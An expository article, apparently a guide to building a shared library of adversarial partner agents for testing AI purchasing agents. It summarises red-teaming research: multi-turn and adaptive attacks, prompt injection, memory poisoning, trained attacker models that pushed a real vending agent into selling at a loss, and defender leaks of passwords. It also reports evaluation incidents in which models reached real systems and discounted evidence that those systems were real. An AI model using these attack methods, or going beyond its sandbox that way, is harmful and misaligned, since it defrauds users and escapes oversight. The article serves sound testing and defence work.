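|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
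| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(The abstract on the ICML conference's site gives older and slightly higher figures for fifteen rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

A vendor who tried each attack only once would have seen 3 failures in 945 battles, compared with 108 over fifteen rounds. The failure rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, so more rounds would probably have produced more failures.

The luck of having more attempts doesn't seem to explain the rise. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without this memory, which also had fifteen attempts, won 0 of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 against 0 is still a large difference. If a developer leaves out the record of past attempts, a prompted partner apparently loses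 most of what makes it dangerous.

With the attacker's instructions held fixed, defenders that started afresh lost 31 of 54 battles, while defenders that remembered the earlier attempts lost 17. When the attacker also had instructions written for one continuous conversation, the defenders lost 8. The main experiment therefore represents a fraudster who opens a new chat after every refusal and meets an agent that doesn't remember the earlier chats. A purchasing agent could face that kind of seller or one that bargains in a single long conversation, so the library should have both.

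### Choosing the attacking model

The attacking model had a large effect on the results. Across all three defenders, Opus won 53 of 315 battles, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Running a library's wholesaler on GPT-5.4 instead of Opus would have made every vendor look safer.

Jain and colleagues also pooled the successful inputs from all three attackers. The pool held 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct inputs as the best single attacker found, but took three times the budget. Inputs counted as distinct unless their text matched exactly, and none matched, so the pooled totals of 25, 30 and 53 are all the battles won against each defender. If the best attacker had fought three times as many battles and kept its win rate, it would have won more, about 45, 48 and 72.

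A better reason to pool attackers is that they fail in different scenarios. Opus won at least once in 13 scenarios, and the other two attackers won in two more. In one of these two, the attacker claims the authority of a game master to get goods for free. Opus won none of its 15 battles there, while GPT-5.4, the weakest attacker overall, won 8.

The defenders also had blind spots, even where their totals were similar. In a larger follow-up, Opus leaked a previous user's password in 30 of 60 battles, against 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In one case, Opus refused a direct request, then printed the password while explaining how to encode it. Gemini accepted a paper because of forged reviewer scores in 26 of 60 battles, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did. Adding a paragraph that told defenders to distrust later additions that contradict the original material cut successful attacks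 across six scenarios from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. It reduced successes with forged scores from 13 of 45 to 0 but left the password leak at 18 of 45. Testing with only one of these two attacks would have made the paragraph look either completely effective or useless.

The code around the model, called the harness, matters as much as the choice of model. Lambda also ran a competition in which every team's harness used the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. In 17,584 usable battles, the best attacking harness had a success rate 23 percentage points higher than the worst. A library therefore has to keep each partner's harness constant, as well as its model and prompt.

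These results have several weaknesses. Most cells in the main experiment hold five battles, and a cell that size with no successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. The defenders had no real tools, so "unlocking a door" meant writing that the door was unlocked. A broader check for protected text raises the total from 108 successes to 152, partly because it counts defenders that only repeated something the attacker had supplied. The gap between one round and fifteen is much too large for these problems to explain, but I wouldn't put much weight on a difference of two or three points between models.

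### Attacks spread over a long task

The attackers in Lambda's experiment were looking for one text that worked, but a partner can also divide an attack into pieces that each look harmless. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 644 such cases in 28 simulated environments, including email, calendars and a web shop. A planner model breaks the malicious task into steps, an attacker model writes the messages and revises them after each response, and a judge model checks whether the task has been done. Each attack had 5 to 20 turns, depending on its type.

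| Attack type | How it works | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | A user gradually talks the agent into a forbidden task | 60% | 46% | 27% |
| Tool chaining | A user requests harmless-looking steps that add up to a forbidden task | 95% | 96% | 73% |
| Objective drifting | Material that the agent reads slowly changes its priorities | 74% | 16% | 5% |
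| Task injection | Planted material connects the agent's real task to a malicious one | 22% | 43% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Planted notes enter the agent's long-term memory and take effect later | 51% | 67% | 39% |

Objective drifting is the case closest to our purchasing agent. A shopping agent has instructions to find cheap products, but a series of listings suggests that something else, such as the brand, matters more. No single listing looks like an attack, so a library that tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

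Spreading an attack over several messages doesn't always help. Against GPT-5.1, a single planted message demanding attention succeeded in 2% of cases, and the drawn-out version in 22%. Against Gemini, the success rate rose only from 41% to 43%, and neither version ever succeeded against Claude. In tests on two other models, extra turns helped the attacker more than extra revisions within a turn. The message limit in a partner's specification therefore affects the score substantially, and curators should choose it carefully.

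GPT-5.1 planned and judged the attacks and was also a target, so its own results are less trustworthy than those of the other targets. In two of the five types, the attacker is the agent's own user. A partner agent would have less authority than a user, so the high rates for tool chaining may not apply when the attacker is a seller.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Frozen replay takes the least computation of any way to reuse a successful attack. The developer saves every message up to the success and sends the same messages, in order, to the agent under test, so the partner needs no model. In Lambda's estimates, a live battle took about 28 model calls and 116,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage), while a replay took about seven calls, all by the defender.

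*Adaptive Adversaries* froze the messages from 62 successful battles and sent each sequence three times to each of the three defenders, for a total of 558 trials. The recordings worked again in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the model that had originally failed, and in 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two. More than half of those 44 came from recordings made against GPT-5.4 and sent to Gemini. Without that combination, the rate on other models is about 5%.

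Even at 67.2%, the model resisted about a third of the time, though it had nominally not changed. So if a vendor replays an old attack once after an update and it fails, the vendor has learned very little about whether the update fixed anything. The vendor has to repeat each recording, and the number of repeats depends on how sure it needs to be.

The 11.8% is a bigger problem for a library made of recordings, because most vendors will be in the position of the other two models. A vendor with a new agent would be tested on recordings made against another vendor's agent and would probably get a flattering score, while the vendors whose agents supplied the recordings would score badly. Of the 62 recorded attacks, 38 had beaten Gemini. With all recordings counted, Gemini failed 61% of the replays, against 19% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Opus. Gemini was also the weakest in the live battles, but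 by a smaller margin, failing 17% against 10% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Opus. If the library consisted mainly of recordings, vendors would have a good reason not to contribute any.

Replay probably works even less well in a real negotiation, where messages depend on earlier ones. Lambda's defenders received each message in a fresh session, so every message had to make sense alone. In a bargaining conversation, the recorded wholesaler's fourth message might thank the agent for confirming its budget. If the agent being tested hasn't mentioned a budget, the test measures how it reacts to a message that makes no sense.

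### Partners trained or searched for against a target

A developer can also train a model to produce new messages instead of saving the ones that worked. The model attacks a target many times, and the developer rewards its successes so that it does more of what worked. A variant that needs less computation keeps the model unchanged and searches for better instructions, as Wang and colleagues did with their bargaining opponent. People can also read the instructions that the search produces.

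Training has trouble starting when the target is strong. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, studied this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Their method makes K attempts at the same case and compares the successes with the failures. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to compare. When one attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of a useful comparison is

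1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 83%. With a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is below 1%, and the attacker learns almost nothing from training. Direct training against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra ended with a success rate of 0%.

The solution was to train the attacker against progressively harder targets, each of which it could already beat occasionally. Training started with GPT-5-nano, moved to GPT-5.6-Luna and finished with Terra. The final attacker beat Terra in 45.0% of test cases when given ten attempts at each, compared with 1.6% when training skipped GPT-5.6-Luna.

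This attacker also worked on models it had not encountered in training, while the recordings mostly failed on new models. With ten attempts, it succeeded in between 22% and 95% of cases against six further models. A standard fixed attack text, tried once, succeeded in 0% of cases against five of them and 3.6% against the sixth. This suggests that a library should store the trained attacker instead of its most successful attacks. The attacker has about four billion parameters, so running it should take little compute. But it writes a single planted text and does not hold a conversation, so a trained negotiator may not transfer as well to new models.

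OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training on a far larger scale, comparable to some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. The attacker and a group of defenders learn at the same time, with the attacker rewarded for causing a failure and the defenders for resisting and finishing their tasks. In OpenAI's own test, a copy of an earlier red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. On ten data-theft scenarios, also tested by OpenAI, it did better than an ordinary GPT-5.5 given attack instructions and used fewer tokens.

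One of GPT-Red's targets was a commercial agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. This is the best evidence that a trained partner can find costly failures in an agent doing business. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so anyone building a shared library would have to train their own partner.

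Trained partners typically become too specialised. When Yin and colleagues continued training their attacker against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, one of the six new models, its success rate against Muse rose from 35.5% to 82.3%, though Muse itself had not got worse. A table comparing that result with the result for a model the attacker had never trained against would mostly show which model the attacker had trained against.

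### Partners that refuse, and partners that change

Most commercial models have safety training, so a model told to defraud someone may refuse. The log then shows a run without a failure, and a careless scorer counts it as a success for the agent under test. *Adaptive Adversaries* lists attackers' refusals as a limitation because they restrict what the benchmark can discover. Refusals may also explain some of GPT-5.4's poor record as an attacker. If the partner refuses, the library should report the run as invalid and replace it.

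Library builders can avoid the problem in two ways. For the attacker in *AgentLAB*, Jiang and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen model already modified not to refuse requests. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) started from a model with its safety training intact and used reinforcement learning to make it a better attacker, including for goals it hadn't seen in training. Both methods produce a model that will help with fraud on request, so the library's maintainers have to be careful about who can download it.

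Another weakness of partners on hosted models is that the provider can update the model, change its default settings or withdraw it. If one vendor tests against the wholesaler in March and another in June, the wholesaler may have become more persuasive or more reluctant to lie without either vendor knowing, even if the prompt and the model's name are the same.

Lambda's results may include an example. In the main experiment, Opus succeeded with the game-master trick against Gemini in none of five battles, but in a follow-up it succeeded in 10 of 15. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. One of the models may have changed, or the two set-ups may have differed in some small way. The team didn't record the providers' revisions, so nobody can now tell which.

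Using an open-weight model prevents most unplanned changes to a partner, because the library can store the exact model file with a checksum, the version of the software that runs it, and the sampling settings. If the curators want a stronger hosted model, they should at least run the partner every month against one open-weight agent that never changes. If the partner's success rate against that agent shifts, the partner has probably changed, and scores from before and after the shift shouldn't appear in the same table.

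A scripted partner can also change when the hosted model that words its messages is updated. In *TERMS-Bench*, the language model chooses only the seller's words, yet all thirteen buyer models got a smaller share of the gain from sellers whose messages gave real clues about their stance than from sellers whose messages gave few. The differences were small, from about 1 to 6 percentage points, and not all were statistically clear. Still, an update that made GPT-5.2 chattier could shift scores without changing the seller's rules.

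### Which method for which purpose

| | Fixed script | Frozen replay | Model with a goal | Trained or searched partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | Days of writing | Very low, once an attack has worked | Hours of writing and checking | Many runs against a target, sometimes enormous computing |
| Cost to run | Almost none | None for the partner | Model calls on every turn | Low for a small model, otherwise as for a model with a goal |
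| Repeatability | Exact rules, and exact wording if it uses templates | Exact messages | Varies between runs, and drifts if hosted | Varies between runs, but the developer can freeze the model |
| Realism | Low outside the situations its author foresaw | High for the original target, poor once the conversation diverges | High | High in what it exploits, sometimes odd in style |
| Typical fault | Can't handle unexpected questions | Works mainly on the agent it came from | Refuses, or depends heavily on model and harness | Specialises in its practice target |
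| Best use | Comparing vendors | Regression checks | Discovery, and comparison if frozen | Discovery |

A regression check tests whether a failure the vendor already fixed has come back. Recordings from the vendor's own agent suit this well because they take so little compute that the vendor can run them after every update, and they were made against an earlier version of the same agent. Scripts are a useful addition for failures that depend on a conversation.

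Comparing vendors requires that they all face the same partners and that none of those partners was developed against an agent in the comparison. Scripts meet both conditions most easily. Models given a goal can too, if the library freezes an open-weight model and its harness and gives every vendor the same number of turns. I would leave recordings out of the comparison. Collecting equal numbers from each vendor would reduce their bias, but a vendor that joined later would still have an advantage.

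Discovering failures requires partners that learn from the agent's replies, ideally running on several different models, and, if the budget allows, a partner produced by training or search. Repeatability matters much less here, because a failure counts even if it is found only once.

Testers can then apply what a trained partner discovers to the other uses. Suppose a trained seller finds that a purchasing agent will pay any invoice that mentions a previous order. The agent's vendor should keep the exact conversation and replay it after each update. The transcript will probably fail against other vendors' agents, so those vendors need a specification of the trick and a seller built from it that can carry on when the agent says something new.

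## Running the tests and reading the scores

A seller built from a specification still has to exchange messages with the vendor's purchasing agent, which other people wrote and which probably uses its own message format. Something also has to start the run, pass messages between the two agents, stop when the budget is spent and check the payment log.

Many benchmarks supply one harness and let the vendor plug in its model. But the vendor's own harness for a purchasing agent may keep notes on past suppliers, ask the user before any payment over $500, or have a second model check each invoice. If the benchmark's harness replaces the vendor's, the test covers none of these features.

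The vendor can adapt its product to fit the benchmark instead. According to the documentation for the AgentBeats testing platform, ten benchmarks may then need ten adaptations, and each can make the tested agent differ from the one customers get. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that some evaluation scripts relied on assumptions that didn't fit every agent. Developers sometimes had to rewrite these scripts, and two vendors that each do so are no longer running the same test.

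### A common connection

AgentBeats makes the test itself an agent, called the *assessor agent*, which holds the task and the scoring rules. It interacts with every *participant* through the same two open standards. One is A2A (Agent-to-Agent), which Google developed for messages between independent agents. As *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains, each A2A agent publishes a card that lists its identity and abilities. Agents exchange messages in a set format and track each piece of work as a task with a status, such as "working" or "completed". A task's finished output is called an artifact. The other standard, MCP (Model Context Protocol), lets agents find and use tools.

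Suppose the library runs the wholesaler that claims to have 40 chairs and has 12. The test follows the sequence in the AgentBeats tutorial. The purchasing agent and the wholesaler each start as a server with an address. The assessor receives a request containing settings, such as the turn limit, and the address for each role. It opens a task, gives the purchasing agent its shopping list and passes messages between the two agents. The purchasing agent looks up stock and makes payments with tools that the assessor provides, so the assessor has its own log of both. At the end, the assessor checks whether the purchasing agent paid the wholesaler for more than 12 chairs and saves the result as an artifact. Both agents are participants, though the library scores only the purchasing agent.

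The connection works for many kinds of agent. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month open competition that drew 298 assessor agents in 12 categories and 467 participant agents from independent teams. The host's newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), describes one track in which teams designed attacking and defending agents, which is close to what a library needs.

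Liu and colleagues also identify five modes of operation, which adapt the standard assessment to practical limits on openness, privacy and reproducibility. For a library, much depends on whose machine runs each agent, and the tutorial describes three arrangements that it could copy:

- The vendor runs everything on its own computer. This is convenient during development, but nobody else sees what happened.
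- The vendor packages its agent as a container, a file that holds a program together with everything the program needs, and the platform runs it. AgentBeats does this on machines belonging to the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with access to the same containers can repeat the run.
- Each agent stays on its owner's machine and communicates over the internet. This protects the vendor's code, but the library can't confirm that the agent at the other end is the product the vendor intends to sell.

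### What the connection leaves to the harness

A2A delivers the seller's message to the purchasing agent's address, and the vendor's harness then processes it. The harness may mark the message as untrusted or paste it next to the user's instructions. It may keep the whole conversation or only a summary, and it may retry a failed payment once or five times. Any of these choices could determine whether the agent pays twice for one order. The vendor should therefore submit the harness it plans to ship, with the same settings, and the library should record the harness version.

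*AgentRFC* (2026) notes that the A2A standard also doesn't specify how much authority one agent may pass to another, when a user must consent, or what records the agents must keep. Signatures on agent cards are optional, so the wholesaler in our scenario can claim to be a large company without proving it.

If the vendor's product deals only with signed partners, it will reject an unsigned wholesaler, and the test will end before the wholesaler can lie about its stock. The library should then give the wholesaler a valid signature, which can show who the seller is but not how many chairs it has.

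### Fresh starts and fixed versions

AgentBeats requires every agent to start each assessment without memory or files from earlier runs. Otherwise, run 200 would test an agent that had already met the wholesaler 199 times. But some attacks need the agent to remember earlier conversations. For example, a seller might plant a false note about a trusted bank account in one conversation and use it in the next. The library can test these attacks by treating both conversations as a single run and clearing the agent's memory only after the second.

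The library has to fix the versions of the vendor's agent and the scorer, as well as each partner's model, prompt and harness. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents' results as highly sensitive to prompts, sampling and tool versions. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ties each evaluation in its FrontierCyber benchmark to a dated snapshot of the challenges, system versions, checks and scoring rules. Scores are comparable only within one snapshot.

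The scorer is the easiest of these to forget. Suppose the library's scorer overlooks payments that a seller splits across two invoices, and the maintainers correct it in June. Vendors tested in July may look worse than vendors tested in May, even if their agents are just as good. The maintainers can rescore the May runs instead of repeating them if they have kept full transcripts, including every message, every tool call and its result, and the payment log.

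### When the shared test is faulty

In the summer of 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that their models had reached real computer systems during security tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. Several of the incidents, though not the break-in at Hugging Face, happened in environments built by Irregular. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 runs. OpenAI (2026) reported a related incident on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one the next day, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). All three companies traced the problem to internet access that a configuration error had left open.

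Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all stem from one issue in a single evaluation scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain, and in a handful of runs, models attacked the real site.

The laboratories' statements only partly support this. OpenAI describes the same coincidence of names, but Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved the shared name. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another evaluation built by the same partner. The open connection was apparently a more widespread problem than the badly chosen name.

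Unlike a mistake in a vendor's private test, a mistake in a shared library affects every vendor that uses it, and comparing vendors may not reveal it. For example, a typo could make the stock record in the wholesaler scenario unreachable. Every purchasing agent would then have to guess whether the chairs exist. Many would fail, and anyone looking at the scores would think the wholesaler was just a difficult partner.

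Faults like this can stay hidden for a long time. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 1,000 runs would have had less than a 10% chance of producing one. So the maintainers need to check the limits directly rather than rely on noticing odd behaviour. Before each batch, a small program inside the container can try to reach outside addresses and cancel the batch if any respond.

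This is a little harder for a purchasing agent, because its model often runs on a provider's servers, which the container needs to reach. The network rules should allow that one connection and block everything else. An instruction to the agent can't replace these rules. The prompts in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests stated that there was no internet access.

Irregular also plans to recheck its scenarios before each run, since people register new domains all the time. A library could avoid most name clashes by giving its invented sellers web addresses ending in ".example", which nobody can register. Its payment tools should work only with test accounts.

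Some tests need real internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute provided it in a security test that began on 25 July so that agents could download tools, but didn't tell them how they were allowed to use it. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events that went beyond the intended limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. If a library scenario uses the open web, the agent's instructions should state the limits, and the network should enforce as many of them as possible.

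When a fault is found, the maintainers have to work out which earlier results it affected. A commentary in SC Media argues that every run should have a dated record of the harness version, the network rules actually in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and where the evidence is stored. Customers should also be told about a serious fault in a set-up they used, even if someone else's test revealed it. With such records, maintainers could tell forty vendors within a day which of their scores are no longer valid.

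Full transcripts, unlike a record of only passes and failures, also let people correct their first interpretation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, partly because the models, in their written reasoning, treated the real systems as simulated. After studying the transcripts further and rerunning parts of them, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real.

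### How many runs a vendor needs

Let p be the chance that the agent under test fails in one run against one partner, for example by paying the wholesaler for chairs it doesn't have. The chance that it gets through the run is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the vendor wants a 95% chance of catching a failure rate of 1%. Then 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05, which gives

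n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 runs. With 40 partners, that makes 11,960 runs. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates.

| True failure rate | Runs per partner for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Runs for 40 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,160 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,360 |
| 1% | 299 | 11,960 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 23,920 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 119,800 |

The 0.5% row is realistic because GPT-5 sold below cost that often when buyers used odd strategies in the coffee market. Running 11,960 tests would use nearly 1.4 billion tokens if each used about 116,000, Lambda's estimate for one of its live battles.

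Even 299 runs per partner won't find every weakness. If an agent fails in 1% of runs against each of the 40 partners, the chance that all 40 produce at least one failure is only about 13%. On average, two partners will produce no failures by chance.

The same formula shows how to read a clean result. Suppose the agent gets through 60 runs against the wholesaler without a failure. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so

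p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which here gives 5%. Even after 60 clean runs, if 100 such sellers approach the agent after release, about five of them could still be paid for missing chairs.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent. A scripted seller that uses templates may send the same words every time, and if the purchasing agent's model also always gives its most likely answer, 299 runs could amount to one run repeated 299 times. The library should therefore vary the quantities, prices, product names and wording. The failure rate is then an average over those variations, so the partner's specification has to list them.

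Many small vendors couldn't afford 11,960 live runs. They could start with 59 runs against each partner, which would usually reveal a failure that occurs in 5% or more of runs, and do the full 299 only where a mistake would be costly and hard to reverse. If ten partners need the full 299, the total is 4,760 runs. Scripted partners would reduce the bill further.

### Why an average can mislead

An agent that never fails against 39 partners but fails 60% of the time against the fortieth has an average failure rate of 1.5%. An agent that fails 1.5% of the time against every partner has the same average, but a vendor should worry much more about the first agent, because dishonest sellers can choose their tactics. Once a few of them discover the one that works 60% of the time, others will copy it, and the agent's perfect record against the other 39 partners won't protect it.

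An average also treats all failures as equally harmful. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested prompt injection against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, with some tasks well above that rate and others well below.

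The tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger, and stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that data theft should not be ignored just because its success rate is low. Downloading and running a malicious script was more worrying still because it often succeeded and could enable many other attacks.

Results for each partner should include confidence intervals, since 60 runs don't measure a failure rate very precisely. If the agent fails in 36 of 60 runs, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 71%.

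A vendor that looks only at its worst partner can also be misled by chance. Suppose the true failure rate is 1.5% against all 40 partners and the vendor does 60 runs with each. About nine times in ten, at least one partner will produce three or more failures, an observed rate of at least 5%, purely by chance. The vendor should run that partner again and estimate the rate from the new runs alone. An estimate that includes the old runs will tend to be too high, because the vendor chose the partner for its high failure count in those runs.

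### When a partner can try again

The 57% success rate in CAISI's test came from trying each attack once. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. A seller whose messages cost almost nothing can easily try 25 times, so 80% is often the more realistic figure.

The rise is smaller than you might expect from the formula above. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The average was only 80%, so the attacks must have varied a great deal, with some succeeding easily and others hardly ever. A vendor should therefore calculate the effect of repeated attempts separately for each partner, because putting an average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

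CAISI repeated the same attacks. With an adaptive partner, the chance of success can change after each refusal. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give the seller about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every refusal, ten attempts give the seller about a 43% chance. In Lambda's experiment, attackers that could see their earlier attempts did far better than those that couldn't. The chance can also fall from one attempt to the next if the purchasing agent remembers the seller and becomes more careful.

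For this reason, a run against an adaptive partner should include the partner's whole series of attempts. If a seller makes 15 attempts in each of 20 runs and never succeeds, the vendor has only 20 independent results, because the attempts within a run depend on one another. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a seller that eventually succeeds in about 14% of runs. A careless vendor could count 300 refusals instead and claim a failure rate of at most 1%.

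The library should also reset each adaptive partner to the same stored state before every run. If a partner keeps what it learned from one vendor's agent, the next vendor's agent faces a stronger opponent and the two scores aren't comparable.

### What a report must state before "passed" means anything

A vendor that says its agent passed could have tested it once against four partners or 300 times against forty. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes that evaluations of any agent report, at minimum, exact versions, full logs, a classification of failures, intervals instead of single figures, and the conditions tested. A report on tests with partner agents also needs the results with honest sellers and the history of any fixes. The entries below are invented for our purchasing agent.

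| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Library version | Library 2.1 with scorer 2.1; purchasing agent build 88 with its release harness; model and network rules as recorded for each run |
| Partners and runs | All 40 adversarial partners, 299 runs each; adaptive partners had up to 15 attempts per run |
| Result for each partner | Wholesaler with false stock: 12 failures in 299 runs, or 4.0% (interval 2.3% to 6.9%); each of the other 39: no failures (upper limit 1.0%) |
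| Benign controls | 40 honest sellers, 20 runs each: 742 of 800 purchases completed |
| Failures fixed and retested | Build 89 checks the stock record before paying; no failures in 299 new runs against any partner; 731 of 800 honest purchases completed, with only 11 of 20 from the new shop that has no reviews |
| Exclusions | 31 runs replaced because the seller's model refused to lie, 9 because of a network fault; two scenarios omitted because the agent can't open files |

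The original failures need to stay in the report after the fix. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 55% chance of getting through 60 runs cleanly. A vendor that simply repeats the batch until it gets a clean one has a 91% chance of success within three tries, without fixing anything. The report should therefore list every batch, including abandoned ones. (Repeated practice against the same partners can also inflate scores in a subtler way, even when the vendor reports everything.)

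The retest has to include the other partners because a change that stops one failure can cause another. It should also include the honest sellers. In the example, purchases fell from 742 to 731 with the extra stock check. The check may have made the agent slightly more suspicious, but the drop could also be chance.

The library should set its rules for excluding runs before testing starts. The rules should let it replace a run in which the seller's model refuses to lie, but not one in which the purchasing agent stops answering. Otherwise, a vendor could improve its score by having the agent go silent whenever a deal becomes difficult. If the agent goes silent with an honest seller, the run counts as an incomplete purchase.

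The library also needs a pass rule set in advance. Suppose the rule requires an upper limit of no more than 1% for every adversarial partner and completion of at least 90% of all honest purchases. Build 89 passes under this rule, but it fails if the rule also requires at least 80% completion with each honest seller, because it falls short with the new shop.

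## Detecting and limiting overfitting to the library

Suppose the purchasing agent passes against all 40 of the library's dishonest sellers. Its vendor mostly cares how it would do against new ones, and the score can overstate that for three reasons. The vendor may have trained the agent on the library's sellers, so that it learned their particular habits. The vendor may have tested many versions and kept the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Or the agent may recognise a test seller and behave differently than it would with a real one.

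Developers can overfit to the library without being dishonest. An engineer who reads a failed run and adds a line to the agent's instructions is training on the partners, and the library exists partly to help her do that. A line telling the agent to check the stock record before paying should help it against any seller that lies about stock. A line telling it to distrust large wholesalers with exactly 40 chairs could raise the score by the same amount, but it will help against one seller in the library and probably nowhere else.

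### Training on the partners

The Axelrod library, an open-source collection of programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is probably the closest long-running precedent for a shared library of partners. In each turn, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. By version 3.0.0, the library held more than 200 strategies, with code from over 50 contributors.

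Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against this collection in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. For most of the strategies, an automatic process played 40 candidates against the library's players, kept the best ten, made variants of them and repeated this for 500 generations. The team then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The winner averaged 2.955 points per turn, compared with 2.857 for DBS, the best human-designed strategy.

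Many of the players in the tournament had also been in the practice pool, so the result mainly shows that practice works against familiar opponents. A second tournament was less familiar because each move had a 5% chance of flipping, so a player that meant to cooperate sometimes defected by accident.

| Strategy | Place without noise | Place with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, trained without noise | 1 | Below 15 |
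| Hidden Markov model, trained without noise | 2 | 6 |
| 16-state machine, trained without noise | 3 | 10 |
| 16-state machine, trained with noise | 5 | 3 |
| Small neural network, trained with noise | 11 | 2 |
| DBS, designed by people to handle noise | 12 | 1 |

The champion chose its moves from a table of exact recent histories, so a single accident could send it to the wrong row. A purchasing agent could have the same problem if it has practised only with sellers that send every invoice once and in the right order. The 16-state machine trained with accidents scored 2.919 in the game without them, slightly lower than the 2.952 scored by a 16-state machine trained without them. In the game with accidents, it scored 2.515, compared with 2.375 for the other machine. A vendor that trains its agent on the library should therefore vary the sellers' behaviour, even if the agent's score on the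 standard versions falls slightly.

Noise changes the game as well as the opponents, so the noisy tournament isn't a pure test of unfamiliar partners. The trained strategies also continued to score well as the library grew. *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament* (2021) ranks a newer strategy first with 2.897 points and the previous winner second with 2.878. Still, Harper and colleagues expect the best settings to depend on the pool of opponents. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) compared 195 strategies and found that different ones led in different types of tournament.

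Players in these tournaments could not inspect their opponents, so none could study the champion and design something to beat it, as a dishonest seller can. The history of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, suggests that the seller would succeed. Researchers published many defences that worked against the attacks they had tried, and other researchers then broke them with attacks designed for each defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that this happened to ten methods for detecting altered images and to seven of nine defences accepted at one conference in 2018.

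Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test against adaptive attackers, and got past all thirteen. No single attack strategy would have worked against every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, which looks doubtful now that trained attackers find ways into language-model agents automatically. Their main result still shows that a vendor can try in good faith to anticipate an adaptive opponent and prepare for the wrong one.

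Evidence from agents that talk is thinner. The 2024 Concordia contest used five kinds of task, such as haggling over fruit and deciding whether to join a strike. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so the 25 teams wrote only the harness. During development, teams tested their agents in public scenarios and saw the results. The organisers then evaluated the agents in 14 held-out scenarios with partners that the teams had not seen. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 is the highest.

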